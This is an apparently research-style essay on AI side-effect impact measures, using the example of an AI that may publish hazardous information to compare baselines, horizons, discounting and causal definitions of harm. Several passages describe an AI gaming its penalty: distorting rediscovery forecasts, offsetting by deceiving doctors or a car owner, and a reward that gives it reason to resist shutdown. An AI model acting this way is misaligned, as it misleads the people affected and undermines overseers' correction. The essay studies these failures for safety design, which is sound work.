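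### The offence-defence balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more systematic way to judge a publication, by how much it would help attackers compared with defenders. The greatest danger comes from attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who benefit from publication because they are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. A ready-made exploit enlarges this zone because using it takes very little expertise.

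Defenders also need to understand the information, but their success also depends largely on whether a good defence exists and how easily it spreads. A software company can often fix a flaw and send the fix to its users within weeks, but for some viruses, nobody has managed to make a vaccine. Weaknesses in social habits can be even harder to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody wants to abolish.

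Whether publishing hazardous information is safer than staying silent can depend on whether defence is possible. In a variation on the publication example, suppose that attackers who have found some information privately cause a 1% chance of misuse each year, and that publishing it raises this to 2%. Over 20 years, staying silent carries an 18.2% risk of misuse. If the information describes a software flaw, and publication leads to a complete fix after one year, publishing reduces the total risk to 2%. If it describes a pathogen for which no defence is possible, publishing increases the risk to 33.2%, even though attackers gain the same advantage in both cases.

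A reviewer can therefore reach opposite verdicts on an exploit and a pathogen method with the same values, since both verdicts aim to reduce misuse. The reviewer needs to know how people would respond. This supports Krakovna's view that the necessary values may be fairly simple, although predicting the response may be difficult.

Shevlane and Dafoe limit their framework to security. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a document that increases misuse might still be worth publishing. They also disagree with Convergence Analysis about rediscovery. Researchers often excuse a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

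### The costs of review

A cautious reviewer may block much harmless work. Suppose one document in 1,000 is hazardous and a reviewer judges 95% of both hazardous and harmless documents correctly. Out of 100,000 documents, the reviewer blocks 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked documents are harmless. Lewis and colleagues argue that people should usually be more careful when they are uncertain, because underestimating a hazard tends to be worse than overestimating it. This advice is reasonable for a single document, but a reviewer who follows it will block even more harmless ones.

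Blocking a document can also increase the danger. In 2013, researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was available. As Lewis and colleagues point out, this also limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. The secrecy delayed the discovery that the toxin was less of a threat than it seemed. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims, including the claim about antitoxins.

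Well-informed reviewers may still disagree. After two laboratories changed a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, a US advisory board recommended in 2011 against publishing the work. Opponents of publication feared the details would help someone create a dangerous strain. Supporters thought the details would help health authorities recognise such a strain in nature. Lewis and colleagues say this argument remains largely unresolved. An AI that learned from reviewers' verdicts on such papers would learn different things depending on which reviewers its designers chose.

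A correct judgment about whether information is safe to release can become outdated. Lewis and colleagues note that information can grow more hazardous if the technique needed to use it becomes much cheaper. A reviewer who approves a document today must therefore consider what its readers will be able to do in ten years, since nobody can withdraw the document once copies have spread.

Information that is dangerous only in combination is especially hard to review. Lewis and colleagues compare such a hazard to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find adds the most danger. Suppose a method has two parts, and attackers have a 90% chance of finding one by themselves and a 10% chance of finding the other. Their chance of getting both is 9%. Publishing the easy part raises that chance to 10%, while publishing the hard part raises it to 90%.

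To judge a document correctly, a reviewer has to know what the attackers are missing, and the document alone does not show this. The hard part may not look dangerous, because it could be a laboratory skill or a new technique with many peaceful uses. A filter that checks each of an AI's answers separately has less information than a human reviewer who follows the field. Someone could ask for the two parts on different days or from two different AIs.

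## Which baseline to use and how far ahead to look

A designer who knows that outbreaks are bad still has to decide what to compare the AI's act with and how many years of consequences to count. In the publication example, these two choices can change the penalty for the same document from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

### Three baselines

The designer can compare the AI's action with a world in which the AI was never switched on (Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline), with inaction from the start, or with stepwise inaction, which restarts the comparison at every step.

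Suppose the AI publishes at the start of the first year, and the penalty is the extra chance of misuse by the end of year 20. On the day of release, all three baselines give the same penalty, because in each one the document is still secret and the risk of misuse is 19.6%, compared with 33.2% after publication.

A year later, the baselines give different results. If nobody has misused the document by then, the risk over the remaining 19 years is 31.9%. The first two baselines still describe a world in which the AI never published, so the difference is 12.3 points. The stepwise baseline starts from the present, when the document is already on other people's computers. The document stays there whether or not the AI does anything this year, so both branches carry a risk of 31.9% and the penalty is zero. The same is true in every later year, including the year in which somebody uses the document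 to kill, so a stepwise baseline can penalize the AI for the release only on the day it happens.

| Extra risk attributed to the AI, in percentage points | Never switched on | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of release, comparing only the present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day of release, looking ahead to year 20 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| One year later, looking ahead to year 20 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 0 |
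| Day of release, looking ahead to year 20, if the AI was guarding the secret | 13.7 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows how the first two baselines can differ. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always safe. If an AI takes over a moving car from a human driver and then does nothing, the car crashes. Similarly, an AI might take over from a human who guards a database of hazardous information. If the database would leak on the first day without a guard, the inaction baseline includes that leak, so an AI that posts the database itself adds no risk by this measure. The baseline in which the AI was never switched on does not include the leak, because the human is still guarding the database.

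Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline has a different weakness, which they mention in a footnote. If the AI failed to start, its operators would probably try again. Suppose they succeeded after a year and the AI then published the document. The baseline risk would be 31.9% instead of 19.6%, and the penalty for publishing now would fall from 13.7 points to 1.4. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI ignore later attempts to start it, but do not work out the details.

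A designer who uses either of the first two baselines also has to avoid penalising the same release every year. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) suggests computing a single penalty at the start by comparing simulations of the AI's whole plan and of inaction. In the publication example, the AI would then be penalised for the 13.7 points only once.

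### What the AI does inside a rollout

If the impact measure can penalize the AI only on the day of release, the penalty depends entirely on the rollout the AI runs that day, which requires an assumption about what the AI does next. Turner and colleagues assume that the AI takes its action and then does nothing. This suits the release of hazardous information fairly well because the harm can occur without further action by the AI. It also covers indirect releases, such as setting a timer to post the document next month, because the timer keeps running in the rollout after the AI has stopped.

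Lindner and colleagues object that an AI that stops after one action cannot complete anything that takes several steps. It can jump, for example, but cannot prepare to land. The same problem arises if an AI plans to warn a hospital about a flaw in its network and install a fix the next day, because the rollout contains the warning without the fix. They suggest the rollout could follow the AI's current policy, meaning what it would actually do next. This would include the fix if the AI was going to install it. It would also leave out protective work that the AI could do but never would. Counting that work made the penalty too small when each test goal was measured by assuming the AI's best effort.

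The baseline branch still has to assume inaction, which Lindner and colleagues call the logical choice there. Otherwise, an AI determined to publish would compare publishing today with publishing at the next step. If steps last a year, the difference is 1.4 points. If they last a day, it is about 0.004 points, and almost no weight on the penalty would be large enough to stop the AI.

The AI also has to simulate many futures, because misuse is a matter of chance. In about 13% of pairs of simulated 20-year futures, somebody misuses the information if the AI stays silent but nobody does if it publishes. A single pair can therefore make it look as if publication prevents misuse. The AI would need about 80 pairs for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities instead of individual courses of events, and in 2021 they knew of no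 impact measure that did so in practice.

### How many years to count

A formula shows how the penalty depends on the number of years, T. If the AI publishes, the chance of no misuse is 0.98^T. If the AI stays silent, there are two ways to avoid misuse. Either nobody rediscovers the information, which has a probability of 0.9^T, or somebody does at the end of year k and the remaining T − k years pass without misuse. The total is

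0.9^T + Σ_k 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1) × 0.98^(T−k) = 1.25 × 0.98^T − 0.25 × 0.9^T

where k runs from 1 to T. Subtracting 0.98^T gives the extra chance of misuse that publication causes:

D(T) = 0.25 × (0.98^T − 0.90^T)

| Years counted | Chance of misuse if the AI publishes | Chance of misuse if it stays silent | Difference, D(T), in points | Extra misuses on average, if misuse can recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
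| 1 | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.8% | 7.8 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.6% | 11.7 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 31.9% | 18.2% | 13.7 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 54.6% | 9.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 83.4% | 3.3 | 0.20 |

The difference grows at first because only the published document is available to misuse. It peaks near year 19 and then shrinks, because other people have probably found the information by then and misuse becomes likely in both worlds. A designer who looks one year ahead needs a weight above 50 to stop publication, and one who looks 100 years ahead needs a weight above 30. At 19 years, a weight of 7.4 is enough.

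A rollout has to be long enough to include delayed effects, as Naiff and Goel warn, but a very long rollout can also hide the harm. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest examining a slice of the future 50 years away. At that distance, an AI that checked only whether misuse had occurred would already miss about a third of the peak difference.

The changes cancel partly because the measure records only whether anyone has ever misused the information, so deaths from misuse in year 3 count the same as deaths in year 90. If the designer instead records the year of the first misuse and uses total variation distance, the penalty stays at 13.7 points for every horizon of 19 years or more. This is because publication makes an early first misuse more likely and a late one less likely, and these two changes no longer cancel.

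Misuse might also happen more than once. Publishing makes the information public about ten years earlier on average, and there is a 2% chance of misuse in each of those years. The expected number of extra misuses therefore rises to 0.2 and stays there, as the last column shows.

Delay also has permanent value if people are working on a defence. Suppose a vaccine ends the danger after 15 years, whether or not the information is published. Publication then adds 13.3 points of risk by year 15, and the difference never shrinks, because the vaccine prevents any misuse that silence would have delayed past that year.

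### Discounting and rare disasters

Instead of choosing one date, a designer can give every future year some weight. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* objects to checking a rollout at a single step, because harm may come later, and gives the k-th future step a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. These weights add up to 1 and shrink with distance. Applied to the publication example, they give

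(1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k D(k) = 0.25 × (1 − γ) × [1/(1 − 0.98γ) − 1/(1 − 0.9γ)]

where k runs from 0 to infinity. Discounting each first misuse according to the year in which it occurs gives the same total.

| Discount factor γ per year | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.96 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 |

Discounting therefore has the same problem as a fixed horizon. An impatient AI gives little weight to the years when the harm occurs, and an extremely patient one gives most weight to a distant future in which misuse has happened either way.

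The penalty also depends on how long a step lasts. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 per step. If a step lasted a month, the yearly factor would be about 0.95 and the penalty 9.5 points. If it lasted a day, the yearly factor would be 0.23 and the penalty 0.6 points. A designer who copied the discount factor from a grid world to a system that acts every few seconds would unintentionally remove nearly the whole penalty.

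A small chance of an enormous loss is a harder case. Imagine a document that, once public, carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion people. The yearly chance of rediscovery is again 10%. For any yearly chance p of misuse and q of rediscovery, the formula above becomes

D(T) = p/(q − p) × ((1 − p)^T − (1 − q)^T)

so publishing this document adds 8.8 chances in a million over 20 years. Compare it with the document in the publication example, assuming that a misuse of that one would kill ten people.

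A penalty that depends only on changes in probability is about 15,000 times larger for the second document than for the first. A penalty on expected deaths is larger for the first document, because publishing it causes about 8,800 expected deaths, compared with 1.4 for the second. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure based on many utility functions can also penalize the first document more, as long as one of the functions counts lives.

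The expected loss seems the better guide, but it depends on a probability that nobody can check. An AI would need about 1.6 million pairs of simulated futures to detect the difference as clearly as 80 pairs do in the publication example, and its model of the world would have to be accurate to about one part in a million. If the AI put the yearly chance at one in ten million instead, the penalty would be a tenth as large, and decades of safe operation would not reveal the mistake. The horizon would also have to be longer, because the extra risk from this document keeps growing until about year 110.

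Ignoring very small probabilities would be dangerous for an AI that publishes a lot, even though it would let the AI do ordinary work. If the AI released 100,000 documents like this one, the expected number of disasters within 20 years would rise by 0.88. Daniel Filan raises a related concern in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of situations for checking proposals. He is unsure that an AI should be free to swing an election by influencing somebody's breakfast, because an AI allowed to decide many closely balanced outcomes could gain a large influence over the world.

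### Closing the door after a release

A baseline affects whether the AI publishes and also what it does after the release. In the standard example of bad behaviour, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break if nobody intervenes, and the AI earns a reward for taking it off the belt. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so saving it counts as an impact. The AI can collect its reward and then put the vase back to undo that impact, which researchers call offsetting. In the experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discounted relative reachability with an inaction baseline led to offsetting, while every penalty with a stepwise baseline avoided it.

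Some penalties avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline, because they ignored reversible changes and gains. The AI could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off carried no penalty to offset. This does not work for a release of information, because nobody can make a public document secret again.

Offsetting can also be desirable. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under a stepwise baseline with rollouts, the AI is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it does nothing afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the AI gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and no reduction for closing it. They therefore recommend a baseline of inaction from the start, which gives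 the AI a reason to close the door.

Filan's collection contains a case closer to the release of an exploit. An AI has almost finished a nuclear power plant that will soon start running, but it has not yet added the safety features. If the AI does nothing now, the plant will release radiation. Under a stepwise baseline, preventing this radiation release counts as a change from the default. Publishing a fix would also count as a change from the default for an AI that has already published an exploit.

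Suppose the fix comes after one year and ends the danger completely. The plan "publish, then fix" has a total risk of 2.0% over 20 years, compared with 19.6% for the inaction baseline. The baseline risk is higher because others may rediscover the flaw, and the example assumes that they would not fix it. The table shows the penalties for two versions of the measure, one that counts every change in the risk of misuse and one that counts only increases.

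| Plan | Inaction from the start, every change | Inaction from the start, increases only | Stepwise with rollouts, every change | Stepwise with rollouts, increases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, no fix | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Publish, complete fix after one year | 0.176 | 0 | 0.137 for publishing, then 0.319 for the fix | 0.137 |

If the measure counts every change, even the inaction baseline discourages a complete fix, because the fix makes the world safer than it would have been without the AI. The AI would do best with a partial fix that reduced the yearly risk from 2% to about 1%, which would match the baseline almost exactly. The stepwise version is worse, because the penalty for the fix is more than twice the penalty for the release.

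Only the inaction baseline combined with a penalty on increases rewards the repair, and it still requires the designer to specify that misuse is bad. This combination also lets the AI publish first and rely on fixing the problem later, although some misuse may occur in between and the fix may fail.

Using the AI's current policy in a stepwise rollout would not solve this. An accurate rollout would predict that, once the exploit was public, the AI had no reason to spend effort on a fix. Stuart Armstrong made the general point in a comment on Vika's post, calling the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. In this case, the plan that looked best before the release may no longer do so afterwards.

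### Repairing the harm or suppressing readers

An AI can also reduce the effects of a document by acting on the people who read it. In another of Filan's cases, an AI paints a car pink. The owner would normally notice and tell other people, which would change the state of many minds and computers. The AI can bring the world closer to the baseline by tricking the owner into not noticing the new colour.

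In the vaccine example from the previous section, the same incentive could lead to deaths. Publishing the vaccine design lowers the risk of an outbreak by 13.7 points, and under the inaction baseline a measure that counts every change penalises that reduction. The AI could earn its reward by publishing the design and then avoid the penalty by persuading doctors that the vaccine does not work.

Vika and Lindner and colleagues distinguish desirable from undesirable offsetting in similar ways. Offsetting is desirable when the AI undoes something it did only on the way to completing its task, such as opening the door, but undesirable when it undoes what the task was for, such as saving the vase. If an AI leaks an exploit while repairing software, the leak is like the open door, and the AI should limit the damage. If its task is to tell people about a vaccine, their knowledge is the purpose of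 the task, and the AI should not undo it.

Some documents fall on both sides of this line. A report on a software flaw may be meant for the engineers who can fix it, but criminals read it too. The AI should offset what the criminals can do without undoing what the engineers have learned, for example by fixing the flaw rather than blocking everyone's access to the report. A measure that counts only increases in misuse would rate both responses equally if they reduced the risk equally. Adding variables, such as whether readers can use the internet freely, would increase the penalty for blocking access. It could also increase the penalty for the fix, because the fix changes the software on many computers.

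One remedy is to keep the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to protect the result. Krakovna and colleagues and Vika's post both favour some form of this. The designer rewards the AI for as long as the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. An AI that earned a reward for every year its vaccine design stayed in use would have a reason not to discredit the design.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the AI ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Second, some tasks, such as answering questions all day, have no finished state. Third, an AI that keeps collecting a reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. The first objection is the most serious for hazardous information, because an AI rewarded for keeping a document public would keep earning that reward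 after the document proved dangerous.

When such a reward is impractical, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the AI receives a task reward. An AI that leaked an exploit during a repair job would then have a reason to limit the damage until it received the reward for that job. Afterwards the leak would be part of the new baseline, so any penalty for the remaining risk would have to come from a rollout at the moment of the restart.

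Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to find the consequences of the task and keep the AI from interfering with them. This works for the vase. But if the task is to publish a document and a pandemic results, the pandemic is also a consequence of the task, so the rule would keep the AI from helping to stop it. The designer would have to specify which consequences the task was meant to have, so the method would again depend on human values.

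A rougher way to separate good offsetting from bad is by how soon it happens. Naiff and Goel think that short-term offsetting is often useful and rarely does much damage, while reversing an old change may hurt people who have come to depend on it. They consider a compromise in which the AI plans over a fixed window and compares the whole plan with inaction during that window. In the publication example, a one-year window would reward a fix within the year but count only 2.0 points of risk. The document would already be public when the next window began, so the AI would never be penalized for the remaining risk.

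### When others would have published anyway

All three baselines, as used so far, reduce the penalty from 33.2 points to 13.7 because other people might have found the same information.

The argument for this reduction starts from the purpose of a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe the baseline as what happens by default. The default may be bad, but they do not count bad outcomes as side effects if the AI did not cause them. One commenter on Krakovna's post asked whether an impact measure should also judge whether the default is good, since doing nothing feels different when it kills someone. Krakovna replied that impact measures do not make such judgements, and that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment.

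The reduction is clearly reasonable in extreme cases. If a newspaper is going to print the information tonight, an AI would prevent almost nothing by keeping quiet until tomorrow. Penalising the AI for 33.2 points might stop it from publishing the information with a warning or a fix.

The first objection to the reduction is that the AI estimates the chance of rediscovery, and it has the same incentive to distort this forecast as its other predictions about strangers. If it puts the chance at 50% a year when the true figure is 10%, the penalty falls from 13.7 points to 2.8, understating the extra risk by a factor of almost 5. Ignoring rediscovery altogether is a smaller error, overstating the risk by a factor of 2.4.

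If several AIs hold the same document and each expects the others to publish it, each may compute a small penalty and publish. This raises the wider question of who is responsible when any one of several causes would have been enough. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, which could help if the baseline also left out what the other AIs would publish. If the other AIs account for about half of the 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, leaving them out would raise the penalty for publishing from 13.7 points to 20.6.

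Following Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ignore rediscovery and choose a policy for the whole field would go further and restore the full 33.2 points. This seems too strict when publication elsewhere is certain and imminent, but it seems a better default than trusting the AI's own forecast. Designers could set the assumed rate of rediscovery themselves, starting low and raising it only on evidence that others are close to the same discovery.

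Rediscovery also reduces the benefit of publishing, but the usual calculation adjusts only the harm. If others would soon have published the same information, readers get it only a few years earlier. So far, the AI has earned a full point for publishing, however soon others would have done so. Suppose its reward is instead the share of the 20 years in which the information is public only because the AI published it.

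| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Extra risk over 20 years, in points | Weight μ needed if the reward stays at 1 | Weight μ needed if the reward shrinks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 13.7 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 66 | 3.7 |

With a fixed reward, an AI that exaggerates the chance of rediscovery can justify publishing under almost any penalty weight. If the reward shrinks as well, a weight of 4 prevents publication at every rate in the table, and the AI gains little by claiming that somebody else would have published the information.

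## Whether harm done by others counts as the AI's impact

Nearly every penalty calculated so far counts a stranger's decision to use the document as part of the AI's impact. Many people would object that the AI only published a text, and the stranger chose to kill with it.

### Where the law cuts the chain

The law often takes this view. Under a doctrine that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discuss in *Causation in the Law*, people are not causally responsible for an outcome if their act led to it only through someone else's later, deliberate act or through a very improbable event. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives the example of Anne, who negligently spills gasoline. If Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire, but if he does so maliciously, the law no longer treats her as a cause. Philosophers often find this reasoning strange, but legal theorists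 find it natural.

One argument for the doctrine is that it treats Bob as responsible for his own choice. He could have walked past the gasoline, and blaming Anne for the fire treats him as if he were a stray spark. Without such a limit, chemistry teachers would be to blame when someone used their lessons to poison people. An AI penalized for everything its readers did would also have a reason to watch and steer them.

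The argument is weaker when the later act is foreseeable. Anne had no reason to expect what Bob did. If she had sold him the gasoline after he told her he meant to burn down a house, few people would excuse her because he was the one who started the fire. People who supply dangerous things also have duties because of what buyers might do. A shop that sells explosives should check its buyers, for example, and that duty makes sense only if a buyer's choice doesn't end the shop's responsibility. Holding the shop responsible doesn't excuse the bomber, since two people can both be fully to blame for the same death.

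An impact measure also differs from a court in purpose. A court decides after the event who should be punished or made to pay, and it can punish Bob. An impact measure has to influence a decision before the event, and it can constrain only the AI.

Copying the legal doctrine into a penalty would therefore have the odd result that the penalty for publishing would be smaller the more malicious the likely readers were. Suppose a quarter of the 13.7 points comes from careless readers, such as amateurs who cause an outbreak by accident, and the rest comes from deliberate attacks. A measure that excluded harm from deliberate attacks would count only 3.4 points, and the weight needed to prevent publication would rise from 7.3 to about 29.

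### The but-for test and actual causes

Lawyers also use a simpler test, under which A causes B if B would not have happened but for A. Suppose the AI publishes the document and somebody uses it in an attack in year 5. The AI's act is a but-for cause of the attack only if nobody else would have made the information public by then, which has a probability of 66%. For an attack in year 20, the probability is 14%.

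If the AI publishes, misuse follows within 20 years in 33.2% of futures. Under the but-for test, only the futures in which silence would have prevented misuse for that whole period count as the AI's impact. These make up 13.7 of the 33.2 percentage points, if the same would-be attackers exist whether or not the AI publishes.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates a well-known flaw in the test with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered it a moment later. Because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, the test implies that her throw didn't cause the breakage, although it plainly did. An AI could use the same reasoning to deny that it helped cause a killing by someone who followed its document, if somebody else's copy would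 have worked as well.

To handle such cases, Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe the world with variables and with equations that determine their values. Halpern's 2015 paper presents the third version of their definition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still uses that version because it is the simplest to state, and describes the Halpern-Pearl approach as the most influential, judging by citations. In this version, X = x is a cause of an event φ if three conditions hold:

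1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had taken some other value x′ while W stayed at w.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the other two conditions.

If W is empty, this is the but-for test. Otherwise, it is the but-for test with some actual facts held fixed. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived had Suzy not thrown, so her throw is a cause.

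A model of a release can have the same structure. Let A mean that the AI publishes, O that others publish the same information, and S that a stranger decides to attack. U_A means that the stranger uses the AI's copy, U_O that the stranger uses the other copy, and M that misuse occurs. If the stranger finds the AI's copy first, the equations are

U_A = A and S

U_O = O and S and not U_A

M = U_A or U_O

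Suppose A, O and S are all true and the stranger used the AI's copy, so U_O is false. If we keep U_O false and change A to false, M becomes false. Under the definition, the AI's publication therefore caused the misuse, even though another copy was available. If every attacker used the AI's copy, the AI would count as a cause in every future with misuse, which is 33.2% of all futures.

Under the definition, an AI that publishes a method nobody follows is not a cause of an attack that used a different method. Similarly, in one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun but B never fires, and a prisoner dies because C loads and fires another gun. A's loading is not a cause of the death, though the original Halpern-Pearl definition made it one, which is one reason for the later revisions. But if B had fired and C had not, A's loading would have been a but-for cause of the death, even though B freely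 chose to pull the trigger.

This definition gives the stranger's choice no special status, so the AI's publication and the stranger's decision are both causes, as are Anne's spill and Bob's cigarette. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that views about what is normal are known to affect what people call a cause, and reviews a refined definition that includes such views. *Graded Causation and Defaults* uses this idea to explain the legal doctrine. Its model represents what Anne and Bob were thinking and ranks how seriously each broke a norm, so Anne's status as a cause depends on how bad Bob's act was. An AI using such a model would have to judge its readers' intentions and know which norms matter most, so the measure would depend on human values.

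### Two publishers and one attack

These definitions only say whether an act is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, every voter is a cause of the victory under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, but each seems less responsible than if the result had been 6 to 5. The degree of responsibility is

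1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. After a 6–5 vote, each winning voter was already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. After an 11–0 vote, five others would have to change sides first, so the degree is 1/6. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Now suppose the AI and a rival laboratory independently publish the same method on the same day, and a stranger uses it to kill.

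| Case | Is the AI's act a but-for cause? | Halpern's 2015 definition | AI's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough, and the model does not record which one the stranger used | No | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| The stranger used the AI's copy | No | Cause | 1 or 1/2 |
| The stranger used the rival's copy | No | Not a cause | 0 |
| Each published half of the method, and the stranger needed both halves | Yes | Cause | 1 |

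"Part of a cause" means that the two publications meet Halpern's conditions only together, because both would have to change to prevent the attack. If the stranger used the AI's copy, the AI's degree of responsibility depends on whether the model may hold fixed the fact that the stranger did not use the rival's copy. If the AI had stayed silent, a determined stranger would surely have used the rival's copy. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a modeller can rule out unreasonable combinations, such as one in which the AI stays silent and the stranger uses neither copy. Ruling this one out lowers the degree from 1 to 1/2.

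These degrees are not shares of a fixed total. The stranger's degree is 1 in every row, so the degrees for the two publishers and the stranger add up to 3 when each publisher supplied half of the method. Having no fixed total suits cases where several people are each fully responsible.

But the degree shrinks as more publishers act independently. If ten laboratories publish the same method, and the model does not record whose copy the stranger used, each has a degree of 1/10. A penalty based on this degree would attribute 3.3 points to each laboratory instead of 33.2. The weight needed to stop each one from publishing would rise from 3 to about 30, so all ten might publish. An AI could not lower its degree in the same way by copying its own document to nine websites, because those copies would not exist if it had published nothing.

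Causes and degrees of responsibility apply only once the harm has happened, but an AI's penalty has to be calculated before it acts. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is better suited to this. It is the average of the agent's degree of responsibility across the situations it considers possible before acting, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

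In the publication example, suppose other discoverers publish their own copies even after the AI has published, and attackers can use any copy. There is a 15.6% chance that the first misuse comes within 20 years and before anyone else has published, in which case the AI's degree of responsibility is 1. There is a 17.7% chance that it comes within 20 years but after someone else has published, in which case the degree is 1/2. The AI's degree of blame is therefore 0.156 + 0.177/2, or 24.4 points.

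Blame depends on the AI's beliefs, so an AI that wrongly thought nobody would misuse its document would have a zero degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero based on what the doctor knew, but high based on what the doctor should have known. A designer could likewise calculate the penalty from what the AI should have expected, perhaps using human experts' estimate of the rate of misuse.

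### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by how much worse off a person is than if the agent had taken some default action. In their example, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only the second kills people who would have recovered without it. These people are 10% of patients, so the second treatment's expected harm is 0.1, while the first's is zero.

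Leaving out background conditions, the harm of an action a with outcome y is

h = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome it might have had, and U is the person's utility. The formula counts only the cases in which the default would have been better. Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. They define benefit by counting only the cases in which the default would have been worse. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

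Let U be 1 if nobody misuses the document within 20 years and 0 if somebody does, and let silence be the default. If the same would-be attackers exist either way, publishing causes an expected harm of 13.7 points and no benefit. But publication might also change people's lives in small ways that affect who turns to violence and when. In the extreme case, misuse after publication and misuse after silence are independent. The expected harm is then 26.7 points (a 0.332 chance of misuse after publication times a 0.804 chance of no misuse after silence), and the expected benefit is 13.1 points, from cases where silence would have led to misuse but publication would not. The net harm is still 13.7 points, but the expected harm before subtracting benefits depends on what would have happened to particular people, which nobody can observe.

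Richens and colleagues also let the designer count harm along only some causal paths. In their example, one thief steals a man's golf clubs a moment before another would have taken them. If the calculation ignores how the theft affected the second thief's behaviour, the first thief has harmed the man. Similarly, if the AI's publication leads others not to publish, a designer can ignore that effect and count the full 33.2 points. But if others publish regardless, there is no such effect to ignore, and the result stays the same.

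The same tool can also exclude the harm from the measure entirely. It distinguishes direct harm, which the agent's action causes with nothing in between, from indirect harm, which passes through an intermediate step. A released document causes harm only through its readers, so a designer who counts only direct harm gets zero, as under the legal doctrine.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing the paths. They also object to default actions, because an agent that takes the default can never do harm under this definition. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, they argue, but if following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. It would also give zero harm for an AI that published hazardous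 findings if its designers had chosen "publish your findings, as scientists normally do" as the default.

Their own definition uses a default utility, d, instead. An act harms a person if

1. the person's utility in the actual outcome is below d, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, in the sense of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

If d is the utility of staying alive, the AI harms everyone who dies in an attack that used its copy, whether or not others would have published. Beckers and colleagues give a similar example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, and still harms the refugees even though rebels were about to kill everyone there.

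They call the harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have led to something worse. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The car harmed him, but not strictly, so its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. The driver replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both collisions. If the model includes that option, the harm is strict.

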